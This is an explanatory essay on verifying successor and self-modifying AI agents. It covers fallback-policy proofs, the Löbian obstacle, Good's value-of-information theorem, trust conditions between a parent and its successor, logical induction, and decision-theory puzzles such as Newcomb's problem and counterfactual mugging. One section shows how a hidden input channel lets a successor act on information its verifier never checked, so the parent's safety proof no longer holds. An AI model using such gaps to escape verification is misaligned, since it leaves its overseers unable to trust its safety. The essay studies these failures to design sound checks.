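### Beating a fallback on every observation

Fallenstein and Soares built their 2014 model on conditional comparisons of this kind. Their agent makes one observation o and then takes one action a. The action includes the state the agent leaves itself in, so it covers any rewrite of the agent's own code. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking a after observing o. The agent needs only a definition of this function in the language of set theory. It can then prove that one action is at least as good as another without calculating the expected utility of either.

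The fallback policy f assigns a default action to each possible observation. The suggester is a deterministic algorithm whose only input is the observation. It returns either an error or an action a, along with a purported proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

If the agent has no valid proof, it takes the action f(o). As long as the theorems of T are true, the agent's expected utility is never lower than that of its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

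Fallenstein and Soares relate this to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Nobody can write a fallback policy that solves the world's worst problems, but "do nothing" is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The fallback policy thus covers "almost certainly not destructive", and the designers choose a suggester that they hope will make the AI "probably beneficial".

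### Averaging over readings that the parent never sees

Soares's causal-graph theorem extends this comparison to a parent that is deciding whether to build such a successor. The successor will act on an observation O′, whose value the parent does not know. Assuming that the parent builds it, let

- p(o′) be the probability that O′ takes the value o′,
- V(o′, a′) be the expected utility if the successor observes o′ and takes action a′,
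- f(o′) be the successor's fallback action and π(o′) the action its program chooses,
- F be the expected utility of the parent's own fallback.

The parent may build the successor only if it can prove that doing so is worth at least F. By inspecting the program, it proves that for every o′, the successor either takes f(o′) or has a proof that V(o′, π(o′)) ≥ V(o′, f(o′)). It doesn't matter whether the successor's code resembles the parent's, as long as this holds. The parent must also be able to prove three premises in T:

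- The successor's theory is sound, so whatever comparison it proves is true.
- The successor's fallback is on average at least as good as the parent's: Σ p(o′) V(o′, f(o′)) ≥ F, where Σ means the sum over all values o′.
- The action installs the successor as designed, so that its choice will certainly be π(O′).

By soundness, V(o′, π(o′)) ≥ V(o′, f(o′)) for every value o′. The parent multiplies each of these inequalities by p(o′), adds them up and applies the premise about the fallbacks:

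Σ p(o′) V(o′, π(o′)) ≥ Σ p(o′) V(o′, f(o′)) ≥ F

Because the installation goes as designed, the sum on the left is the expected utility of building the successor, which completes the proof. The first two sums use the same probabilities because both describe the same successor, the first as it will behave and the second as it would behave if it always took its fallback action. Only the last step compares building the successor with leaving it unbuilt.

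In the coin example, suppose O′ is a camera image of the coin that both the suggester and the verifier receive. Parent and successor have the same fallback, which is to decline the bet and collect $20. On heads, the successor gets $50 if it bets and $20 if it declines. On tails, no proof in a sound theory can support the bet, so the successor gets $20. The parent can therefore prove, without knowing how the coin landed, that the successor will average at least $20. The theorem gives only this lower bound. The actual average could be anything from $20 to $35, depending on how often the suggester proposes the bet on heads, which the parent has proved nothing about.

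Soares shows that an agent can prove what it needs to about its surroundings in at least one environment, Botworld. Botworld is a simulated grid of squares populated by robots, each of which runs a program on its own processor. Soares turns it into a causal graph with nodes for each square and each robot at each time step, and for every tick of a robot's processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that it controls which program it will run at the next step and which program a robot it constructs will run.

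Few agents outside a simulation could be certain of this. In the relaxed version of the theorem, installation fails with probability q, and the expected utility is W when it does. The parent then replaces the premises about fallback and installation with a single inequality:

qW + (1 − q) Σ p(o′) V(o′, f(o′)) ≥ F

Suppose one installation in a hundred fails. If a failure leaves an agent that declines the bet, W is $20 and the inequality holds. If a failure loses all the money, the left-hand side is $19.80 and the parent may not go ahead unless the successor's fallback is worth a little over $20.20. Fallenstein and Soares allow for the same possibility more generally, as a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which "observe, then act" no longer describes what the agent does.

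### What it costs to assume soundness

The soundness premise still runs into the Löbian obstacle. If parent and successor used the same theory, that theory would have to prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback on every observation, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the procrastination paradox with an agent that assumes soundness. Its goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, which is its fallback, or wait, which leaves it in the same position at the next step. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a reliable proof that waiting again is just as good, so it waits at every step and never presses the button. An agent that reasons in standard set theory can't complete this argument, because it can't assume that its later proofs are reliable,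 so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents procrastination in this case, and a solution to the obstacle must still prevent it. Reasoning with probabilities does not automatically help. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the obstacle, but it procrastinates in almost the same way.

A more promising approach uses an endless sequence of theories that Fallenstein constructed in 2013. Every theorem of every theory in the sequence is true, and each theory can show that the next one proves only true statements of the form "for every n, this mechanical check succeeds", such as "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n time steps". A comparison of expected utilities over an unlimited future does not obviously have this form. Fallenstein and Soares therefore weight the utility at each time step so that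 the weights have a finite total, and replace the comparison with a series of checks. For every pair of cut-off times m and n, the action's utility up to m, plus the highest utility possible at all later steps, must be at least the fallback's utility up to n. As m grows, the highest utility possible at later steps shrinks towards zero, so passing every check is equivalent to passing the original comparison. Each check is a finite calculation, provided that the utilities, the weights and the weights' total are computable fractions. Fallenstein and Soares state that an analogue of their theorem follows, but omit the details for lack of space.

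### Why the coin trick fails, and how a hidden channel revives it

The trick worked because the proposal carried information that the verifier lacked. That can't happen in Soares's graph, because the successor's choice depends on O′ alone and its verifier conditions on O′. The agent therefore doesn't average $15, whether or not O′ shows the coin. If O′ shows the coin, the verifier compares the bet with the fallback given the side that is showing, and the bet fails verification when that side is tails. If O′ is blank, the suggester, which is a deterministic function of O′, proposes the bet either always or never, so the agent averages $30 or $20.

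A suggester that also tossed a private coin would do no harm if the coin were unrelated to the bet, because the result would be a mixture of actions that are each at least as good as the fallback. A private input can do harm only if it carries information about the outcome beyond what O′ already contains.

Suppose the camera feeds the suggester but not the verifier. O′ is blank, the verifier accepts a valid proof that the bet is worth $30, and the suggester again proposes the bet only on tails. The agent is back to $15. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because one of its premises is now false. The successor bets on tails and declines on heads, which no function of a blank observation can do, so the installed agent differs from the one in the parent's proof.

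The parent must therefore inspect everything that reaches the suggester, as well as the verifier and the motors, though it still need not understand the suggester's program. A camera cable is easy to find, but a clock might also give the suggester information about pressure if pressure varies with the time of day. Private memory is a hidden channel too, since it can carry yesterday's readings into tonight's proposal. In their model, Demski and colleagues treat any persistent memory as part of the observation, which is the safe convention here.

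One remedy is to give the suggester only the information the verifier receives. The other is to send the verifier all the suggester's inputs, but that makes the proofs harder. When the successor had to prove only that an action led to G or ∅, it could leave readings out of its theorem. It can no longer do so, because "the bet is worth $30" does not imply "the bet is worth $30 given that the coin shows tails". A successor with a thousand-pixel camera must therefore prove its comparison for the actual image, or prove that the pixels it ignores make no difference.

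The parent also can't safely treat a hidden channel as an occasional installation failure. Take the successor with the blank observation, whose intended program is to bet. On tails it bets. On heads it declines, which counts as a failure worth $20. The relaxed inequality becomes ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 ≥ 20, which holds even though the successor averages only $15. The error is that the inequality values the successful half as if success were independent of the coin, but success happens only on tails. The inequality is reliable when the cause of failure doesn't otherwise affect utility, which is plausible for a cosmic ray but not for a rival trying to take over the machine. Otherwise the proofs have to condition each V(o′, a′) on the installation having succeeded, as Soares does when he translates his result into the terms of the earlier paper. The bet is then worth $10, and the verifier rejects it.

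A suggester can also know more than the verifier by having thought for longer, even if both have the same inputs. Suppose a bet pays $50 if some distant digit of π is even and $10 if it is odd. A verifier that has not calculated the digit might reasonably treat the two outcomes as equally likely, while a suggester that has calculated it could propose the bet only when the digit is odd. The 2014 model avoids this problem because set theory determines the digit, so the bet's expected utility is either $50 or $10, and a sound theory proves only the true comparison. However, the agent then can't act on a mere estimate of something it could in principle calculate.

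Practical agents would need such estimates all the time, and the theory for them is much less developed. Demski and colleagues observe that agents with limited computing power have no sharp line between what they know and what they don't, because some inferences are merely harder than others. They start from logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It requires only that an agent's beliefs be hard to exploit, not impossible. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post from 2018, sets out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would approve successors like itself in any environment. Logical induction satisfies some of these conditions in the limit of unlimited thinking time. According to the post, its proof may have serious problems.

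### How much a fallback guarantees

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee is only as good as the fallback. Suppose the camera costs $1. If the successor always declined the bet, it would end up with $19, which is less than the parent's $20, so the premise about fallbacks fails and the parent may not build it. With a competent suggester the successor would average $34, but the parent can't count on a suggester that it doesn't trust. (Whether a sensor is worth its cost is a separate question, about the value of information.)

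The parent can avoid this problem by writing a fallback policy that depends on the observation, such as "bet on heads, decline on tails". The parent can prove that this policy is worth $34 after paying for the camera. But it has to work out for itself what the successor should do with each reading. That is easy for a coin but infeasible for an image of a thousand pixels, where the parent would need a cruder rule that still justified the camera's price.

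A fallback should be simple enough to reason about. In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares show that this causes trouble because the machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine would accept a proof of anything, and its suggester might happen to propose the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. This problem doesn't arise if the fallback is to do nothing, so it is much easier to prove that a rewrite is better.

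An agent that accepts any plan meeting a fixed threshold of expected utility can accept one much worse than the best it has found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent with a threshold of 2 × 10¹⁵ that finds an action worth 10¹⁶. It might then decide to take that action with probability 30%, do nothing with probability 60% and destroy 10¹⁶ units of utility with probability 10%. This lottery has an expected utility of exactly 2 × 10¹⁵, so it meets the threshold. An agent that kept its best plan so far as a fallback, and changed plans only for an improvement, would reject the lottery once it had found the better action.

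Such an agent can still settle for far too little if it acts too early. In another of their examples, an agent has to save humanity from an asteroid, and its initial fallback is to do nothing. Its suggester first proposes saving a thousand people immediately and then shutting down. This is provably better than doing nothing, so the agent does it and shuts down before it can look for a way to save the billions of others.

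## When should a parent expect a better-informed successor to choose at least as well?

The coin bet pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and an agent that declines it gets $20. A parent can prove that a successor with a free camera will average at least $20. That is a poor reason to hand over the decision, because the parent can average $30 by betting without looking. The parent needs a reason to expect the successor to do at least as well as the parent's own best choice.

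The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent that can still choose any of the same acts. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every possibility before any observation. It then conditions on what it observes, replacing each probability with the probability given that observation, and takes the act with the highest expected utility. As Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson anticipated Good's argument in a 1931 paper.

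### Good's theorem

Let V(a) be the expected utility of act a under the prior, V(a | e) its expected utility after the agent observes e, and p(e) the probability of observing e.

1. The prior is an average of the probabilities the agent might have after observing, so V(a) = Σ p(e) V(a | e) for every act a.
2. After observing e, the agent takes the best act given e. Call it b(e). Then V(b(e) | e) ≥ V(a | e).
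3. Multiplying by p(e) and adding over all observations gives Σ p(e) V(b(e) | e) ≥ Σ p(e) V(a | e) = V(a).

The left-hand side of step 3 is what the agent expects if it observes before choosing. Since the inequality holds for every act a, it holds for the act the agent would have chosen without observing. The two sides are equal exactly when one act is best whatever the agent observes, so information has value only when it might change the choice.

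Good's proof resembles the proof of Soares's theorem, since both average over readings that the parent never sees. But Good's agent has to find the best act for each reading, while Soares's successor only has to match its fallback. Good's stronger conclusion therefore requires that the parent can rely on its successor to choose well.

### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the sensor shows the correct side of the coin with probability q, whichever way the coin landed. If the sensor shows heads, the chance of heads is q and the bet is worth 50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q dollars. If it shows tails, the bet is worth 50 − 40q dollars. The successor bets whenever the bet is worth more than the $20 it would get by declining.

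| Accuracy q | Value of the bet if the sensor shows heads | Value of the bet if the sensor shows tails | Successor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 0.6 | $34 | $26 | $30 |
| 0.75 | $40 | $20 | $30 |
| 0.9 | $46 | $14 | $33 |
| 1 | $50 | $10 | $35 |

At q = 0.9 the successor bets on a reading of heads and declines on a reading of tails, so it averages ½ × 46 + ½ × 20 = $33. At q = 0.6 the bet is still worth $26 after a reading of tails. The successor bets whatever the sensor shows and might as well not have one. The sensor starts to pay at q = 0.75, and above that the average is 15 + 20q dollars. (A sensor that is right less than a quarter of the time is also useful, because the successor can read it backwards.)

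The 0.75 threshold is specific to this bet. If declining paid $25, a reading of tails would change the choice once q exceeded 0.625. A parent therefore can't tell from a sensor's accuracy alone whether a successor will benefit from it.

The successor does better only on average. At q = 0.9, there is a 5% chance that the coin shows heads and the sensor shows tails. The successor declines and gets $20, whereas the parent would have bet and got $50. There is a 45% chance that both show tails, in which case the successor gets $10 more than the parent would have. The net gain is 0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = $3. Proofs that an action leads to G or ∅ covered every outcome, but Good's theorem covers only the average, so the successor can do worse than its parent on any given night.

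### What a successor must share with its parent

Good had in mind one agent that decides whether to look before it chooses. When a parent considers building a successor, the theorem needs these conditions:

- Parent and successor have the same utility function.
- They have the same prior.
- The successor conditions on what it observes.
- Observing costs nothing.
- The successor can still choose any act that was open to the parent.
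- Observing has no effect on the world except through the successor's choice.

The condition on utility matters most, because the successor uses its sensor to pursue whatever goal it has. Suppose a design error makes the successor prefer less money. The parent then gets less money on average as the sensor improves. Without a sensor, the successor declines the bet and the parent gets $20. With a sensor of accuracy 0.9, it bets only when the sensor shows tails, so the average is ½ × 20 + ½ × 14 = $17. With a perfect sensor, the average falls to $15.

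A different prior may do no harm. Suppose the successor starts with probability r that the coin landed heads, while the parent still thinks the coin is fair. With the 0.9 sensor, the successor makes the same choices as before for any r between 1/28 and 3/4, and the parent still expects $33. Above 3/4 the successor bets whatever the sensor shows, and below 1/28 it always declines. A successor that is 97% sure of tails before it reads the sensor therefore averages $20, which is $10 less than the parent could get by betting without the sensor. The agents must also agree about how the sensor works. A successor that wrongly believes the sensor is wired backwards bets only when it shows tails, and averages $17 even though its goal and its prior are right.

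A sensor's cost reduces the gain from using it. The 0.9 sensor is worth up to $3, so a parent that pays $4 for it ends up with $29, $1 less than it would have had without the sensor. Waiting for a reading can also reduce the gain, and may remove options. If the bet closes before the sensor gives a reading, the successor can only decline, and gets $20. A pressure gauge that takes hours to settle might leave the tank controller too little time to fill the tank that night.

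Observing can also disturb what the agent observes. Suppose the coin lies under a cup, and the arm that lifts the cup turns heads to tails half the time, so the chance of heads falls to a quarter. Even a successor that allows for this averages only $26 with a sensor of accuracy 0.9. Other agents can also cause the disturbance. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) mentions games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

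The condition on updating doesn't require the successor to become certain of anything, although Good's proof assumes that it does, for example by learning that the sensor shows heads. A blurred image might make heads 90% likely without giving the successor any statement that it could add to its beliefs with certainty. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that update on such uncertain evidence by Richard Jeffrey's rule. More surprisingly, the condition can fail even when all the evidence is certain and true.

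### True messages that lead to worse choices

Good's proof assumes that the possible observations form a partition, meaning that they divide the possibilities into groups that don't overlap, and the agent learns which group contains the truth. A successor can violate this assumption without ever believing anything false.

Suppose the pressure in the pipe is equally likely to be low, medium or high. A bet pays $40 if the pressure is medium and $4 otherwise, and declining pays $20. The bet is worth ⅓ × 40 + ⅔ × 4 = $16 to the parent, so the parent declines. Its successor has two detectors. One sends the message "not high" whenever the pressure is not high, and the other sends "not low" whenever it is not low. The successor conditions on the content of every message it receives.

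If the pressure is low, the successor receives only the message "not high". It rules out high pressure, treats low and medium as equally likely, and values the bet at $22, so it takes the bet and gets $4. If the pressure is high, it receives only "not low", and again takes the bet and gets $4. If the pressure is medium, it receives both messages, takes the bet and gets $40. The successor therefore always bets and averages $16, whereas an agent with no detectors would have had $20.

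The successor's mistake was to ignore the fact that the other detector had sent no message. When "not high" arrives alone, the pressure cannot be medium, because at medium pressure "not low" would have arrived too. A successor that conditioned on exactly which messages had arrived would know the pressure every time and average about $26.67.

These detectors are sound, so a parent could prove the central trust lemma for this successor. The lemma is enough if the successor acts only on proof. If it acts on expected utility, the parent must also check that the successor conditions on everything it received, including the fact that it received nothing else.

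Geanakoplos's *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* sets out axioms for agents that process information imperfectly. The successor with two detectors satisfies nondelusion, because it never rules out the truth. It also satisfies the axiom that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. It fails the axiom that evidence be nested. Under that axiom, any two sets of possibilities the agent might be left with must either have nothing in common or lie one inside the other, but "low or medium" and "medium or high" share only "medium".

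An agent can safely ignore the absence of a signal when its evidence is nested. Suppose that in the original coin bet a lamp lights only on tails, and the successor draws no conclusion when the lamp stays dark. If the coin lands tails, the successor sees the lamp light and declines the bet. If the coin lands heads, the successor still thinks the odds are 50–50, values the bet at $30, and takes it. It averages $35, as much as any agent could, even though it makes the same kind of mistake.

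### What the parent must believe about the successor's beliefs

A parent may be unable to check its successor's prior and updating method separately, perhaps because a learning process produced both. It could still approve the successor if its own probabilities were related in the right way to whatever probabilities the successor ends up with.

The best-known proposal for this relation is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984 for an agent's opinion of its own future beliefs. Let π be the parent's probabilities now and P the successor's later probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. The parent satisfies reflection if, for every statement φ and every set of probabilities ρ that the successor might have,

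π(φ | P = ρ) = ρ(φ)

For example, if the sensor is 90% accurate, the successor will give heads a probability of either 90% or 10%. If the parent assumes that the successor's probability will be 90%, the parent's own probability for heads is also 90%.

Reflection yields the conclusion of Good's theorem without a shared prior. Given that the successor ends up with ρ, the parent values every act as the successor does, and so prefers the same act. Averaging over every ρ gives the same inequality as before. If the successor shares the parent's prior and conditions on a partition, reflection holds automatically. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft also proposes a trust formula, meant to let a parent rely on a probabilistic successor's estimates.

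It would not be enough for the parent's probability to equal the average of the successor's possible probabilities. The successor that reads its sensor backwards gives heads 90% half the time and 10% the other half. These average to 50%, the parent's own probability. But if the parent assumes the successor gives heads 90%, the parent gives heads 10%.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that reflection demands too much when an expert is modest, meaning unsure what its own probabilities are. The successor with the lamp is modest. When the lamp is dark, it thinks the coin might be tails, but on tails it would have seen the lamp lit and given heads a probability of zero. So it is unsure whether its own probability for heads is 50% or zero. The parent knows that the successor gives heads 50% only when the coin shows heads. Given that figure, the parent is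 certain of heads, where reflection would require 50%. Reflection fails, although the parent would gladly let this successor make any decision that depends on the coin.

A common repair, called new reflection, is for the parent to adopt the probabilities that the successor would have if it learned what its own probabilities were. The successor with the lamp passes this test, but so does an "anti-expert" described by Dorst and colleagues, which always gives the truth a probability of 20%. If it learned its own probabilities, it could work out the truth from them, so the parent satisfies new reflection. But on heads this successor values the coin bet at $18 and declines, and on tails it values the bet at $42 and accepts. It averages $15, which is the worst possible result.

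Their own proposal is total trust. Let X be any quantity that depends on the state of the world, such as the profit from a bet, and let t be any threshold. Write E for the parent's expectation and E′ for the successor's, whatever it turns out to be. The parent totally trusts the successor if, for every X and t,

E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If the parent learned only that the successor's estimate of a quantity X was at least t, the parent's own estimate of X would also be at least t. The condition must hold for every quantity, including −X, so if the parent learned only that the successor's estimate of X was at most t, the parent's estimate would also be at most t.

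The link between total trust and decisions is easy to prove when there are two acts, betting and declining. Let X be the utility of betting minus the utility of declining. The successor bets when its estimate of X is at least zero. If the parent totally trusts the successor, it also expects X to be at least zero in those cases, so it expects to lose nothing from the bet. When the successor declines, its estimate is below zero, so the parent expects to lose nothing then either. The parent therefore expects letting the successor choose to be at least as good as always betting or always declining. Dorst and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set of possibilities, the parent totally trusts the successor exactly when, in every decision, it expects to do at least as well by letting the successor choose as by choosing for itself.

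Simple trust is a condition on single statements, so it would be easier to check than total trust. It requires only that if the parent learned that the successor gives φ a probability of at least t, the parent's own probability for φ would be at least t. But a parent can trust every one of the successor's probabilities in this way and still be right not to let it decide. Dorst and colleagues found such a case with three possible states.

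| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Parent's probabilities | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Successor's probabilities in state 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.90 |
| Successor's probabilities in state 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Successor's probabilities in state 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.60 |

The successor takes the bet in every state, and the parent expects to lose as a result. Yet the parent satisfies simple trust for every statement about the states, and even the corresponding condition for conditional probabilities. The expected payoff depends on how three probabilities balance against one another, and no condition applied to one statement at a time accounts for that balance.

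Reflection implies total trust, which implies both simple trust and new reflection. None of these implications reverses in general, but reflection and total trust are equivalent when the successor is certain of its own probabilities.

That equivalence holds only if the parent is to trust the successor on every question. Suppose the camera gives a clear image of the coin half the time and a blurred one otherwise. A clear image tells the successor which side is showing. With a blurred image, it is 80% confident in its guess but right only 70% of the time. Reflection fails because the successor is overconfident. Now suppose a bet is worth taking only if the chance of heads is at least 75%. The successor bets when it sees a clear image of heads, where the chance of heads is 100%, and when it sees a blurred image that it reads as heads, where the chance is 70%. These cases are equally common,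 so the chance of heads when it bets is 85%, and the parent does better by letting it choose than by always betting or never betting. The same holds for any decision that depends only on the coin. The parent could do better still by overruling the successor on blurred images, but only if it knew which images were blurred.

Total trust is the right target for a parent that wants verified safety, but it is a condition on the parent's own probabilities, so a parent that is badly wrong about its successor can still satisfy it. The parent would have to derive total trust from the successor's design, as it derived its trust in the proof-based setting. For instance, it could prove that the successor shares its prior and conditions on a partition.

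### When the successor has only thought for longer

Good's theorem does not cover a successor whose only advantage is computing power. In the bet on a distant digit of π, having time to calculate the digit differs from having a perfect sensor, because the digit follows from arithmetic. The laws of probability require that whatever follows from a certainty be certain too, so an agent that obeys them and is certain of arithmetic has nothing to learn from calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of any true claim about a digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

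Their alternative is logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n is the algorithm's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. The algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Such an algorithm must eventually learn any pattern that an efficient strategy could spot, because otherwise a trader could profit from the pattern without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard.

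The algorithm's later self is like a successor that has done more computation. One of their theorems shows that the algorithm's current probability for a statement φ approaches the probability it expects to assign later. They note that this alone isn't trust, because the algorithm could give φ a probability of one half while expecting its later self to discover the truth and then believe the opposite, like the successor that read its sensor backwards.

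No good reasoner can satisfy the natural next requirement, simple trust, for every statement. Simple trust requires that the probability of φ today, given that its later probability exceeds p, is at least p. Suppose φ is the statement "my later probability for φ will be below p". If the algorithm learns that its later probability will exceed p, it knows that φ is false and should give it a probability near zero. As with the modest successor, the earlier reasoner knows the later probability exactly, and so has information that the later one did not use.

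The self-trust theorem avoids this by blurring the threshold. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later probability of φ is at most p, 1 if it exceeds p by more than a small margin δ, and in proportion in between. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the algorithm's expectation on day n. Then

Eₙ(φ × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w)

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. The more clearly the later probability exceeds p, the more that case counts, and over the weighted cases the algorithm now gives φ a probability of at least about p. Apart from the blur and the shortfall, this is simple trust. It applies to any sequence of statements, one for each day, that an efficient program can generate, and the later day can be almost any later day that is easy to specify.

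The algorithm comes to trust its own later conclusions, including those it reaches by spotting patterns, without having to prove them true. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the algorithm never asserts that everything it comes to believe is true.

However, a theorem about a limit permits any finite number of failures. For any tolerance, such as one percentage point, there is some day N after which the shortfall stays below that tolerance. The fuller account, *Logical Induction* (2016), notes that its definition of learning in a "timely manner" puts no limit on N, so convergence can take a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues list the poor bounds on convergence among the method's drawbacks. They also point out that a logical inductor does not make decisions, so a parent would still need an argument that trustworthy beliefs lead to good choices.

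The theorem also describes a single algorithm running for longer, but a parent usually wants to switch on something new. A rewritten successor is a different algorithm, and a successor with a pressure gauge receives statements that no theorem prover could have supplied. The theorem as stated covers neither case. Even if the successor were the same algorithm with more time, a parent deciding on day 1,000 would need a bound on the shortfall for that day, which the theorem does not give.

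## When would a parent prefer that its successor not act on what it learns?

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, assumes that observing affects the world only through the agent's choice. A sensor violates this assumption if it disturbs what it measures, or if someone else predicts how the successor will respond to the readings and acts on that prediction. A parent may then prefer a successor that has the information but does not use it in the ordinary way.

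### Newcomb's problem with a sensor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty.

An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. If the predictor is never wrong, taking one box is a sure sign of $1,000,000 and taking both is a sure sign of $1,000, so the agent takes one box. A causal agent considers only what its choice causes. The money is already in place, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

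Suppose the evidential agent has a sensor that shows what is in the closed box, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that the box is full. Once the agent sees the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 whatever it sees. It therefore takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, which is $999,000 less than it would have got without the sensor, even though the sensor is free and perfectly accurate.

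The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. An evidential agent without the sensor prefers one box whenever the predictor is right with probability above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, that agent averages $990,000, while the agent with the sensor averages $11,000. Such a predictor is plausible when the agent is a program, since anyone with a copy of the code can run it on invented readings.

The loss comes from how the successor uses the sensor. A successor that sees a full box and still takes only that box gets $1,000,000. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general form of this weakness, in which an agent that updates on its observations can fail to commit to a choice that looks bad by itself but is part of the best policy. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that the traveller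 will pay him in town. A traveller that updates on its observations would see no reason to pay once it was safely in town, so the driver leaves it in the desert.

Even a parent that uses causal decision theory has reason to build a successor that takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, if it does so before the predictor reads the successor's code, because the design then causes the prediction. If the predictor has already decided, the parent prefers a successor that takes both boxes.

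### Secrets and threats

A sensor can also do harm when nobody has special predictive powers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is rewarded for accuracy, so he states the probability he believes.

If Alice sees that her card is low, she shows it and loses nothing. But Bob can then infer that any card she hides is high, which costs her $1. On average she loses 50¢. If she visibly commits to hiding every card, Bob always answers ½ and she loses only 25¢.

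Suppose a parent builds a successor to play Alice's part. A successor that can't see its own card does best to hide it, and loses 25¢. If the parent adds a card reader and Bob knows about it, the average loss rises to 50¢, even if he knows nothing about the successor's code.

This is a case of strategic ignorance, in which an agent gains because others know that it lacks some information. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly pointed out that being unreachable can protect someone from threats, because a threat that never arrives can't change their behaviour.

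*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) poses a problem in which a blackmailer can start a program that will do an agent $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. She therefore blackmails an agent that takes the demand as given, because it will pay $1,000 to avoid the larger loss, but not an agent that she knows will refuse.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes it, including in the blackmailer's prediction. It therefore refuses even after receiving the demand, reasoning that if its procedure refuses, the blackmailer would almost certainly not have made the demand.

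A parent can protect its successor from blackmail by leaving out the message channel, which also blocks useful messages, or by keeping the channel and building the successor to refuse to pay. Either protection depends on what the blackmailer believes. Suppose that, with probability e, she wrongly expects a refusing successor to pay. The refusing successor then loses e × $1,000,000 on average, while a paying successor loses about $1,000. Refusing is the better policy only if e is less than about 1 in 1,000.

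### Counterfactual mugging and the broken sum

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Before the flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

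A successor that updates on learning the coin landed heads refuses to pay the $10, because it can no longer receive the $100. A parent that builds its successor before the flip therefore has a reason to fix how the successor will respond to heads. A parent that already knows the coin landed heads, and updates in the ordinary way, has no such reason.

If the parent doesn't bind its successor, a safety proof that assumed ordinary updating can be badly wrong. Soares's theorem lets a successor depart from its fallback policy on any sensor reading where it can prove that another action is at least as good. Suppose Omega flips a coin, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails only to agents that would have paid on heads. The fallback is to pay on heads, which is worth $45 in advance. On heads, the successor proves that refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$10, so it refuses. In its proof,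 the parent averages over heads and tails, ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = $50, and concludes that the successor improves on its fallback by $5. In fact the successor gets nothing on either side, because Omega doesn't pay an agent that would refuse on heads.

The successor's own proof is correct, but the parent's sum is wrong because it holds the payoff on tails at $100, when that payoff depends on the response to heads. In Newcomb's problem with a sensor, the response changes the probabilities instead. The successor is certain to see a full box if its policy is to take one box, and an empty box if its policy is to take both. Averaging over readings gives the right expected utility only if the response to each reading changes neither the payoffs on other readings nor the probability of any reading.

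The older proofs, which show that an action leads to G or to the null outcome ∅, still hold despite this problem because they rule out bad outcomes one by one instead of comparing averages. But they give the successor no reason to pay. A parent that wants the $45 needs a verifier that compares policies, so that it can approve paying even when paying is worth less than refusing, given everything the successor now knows.

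### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent picks the response to each observation that looks best under its prior, before it takes any observation into account. If the coin lands heads, the agent knows this but pays anyway, because before the flip it would have wanted to commit to paying.

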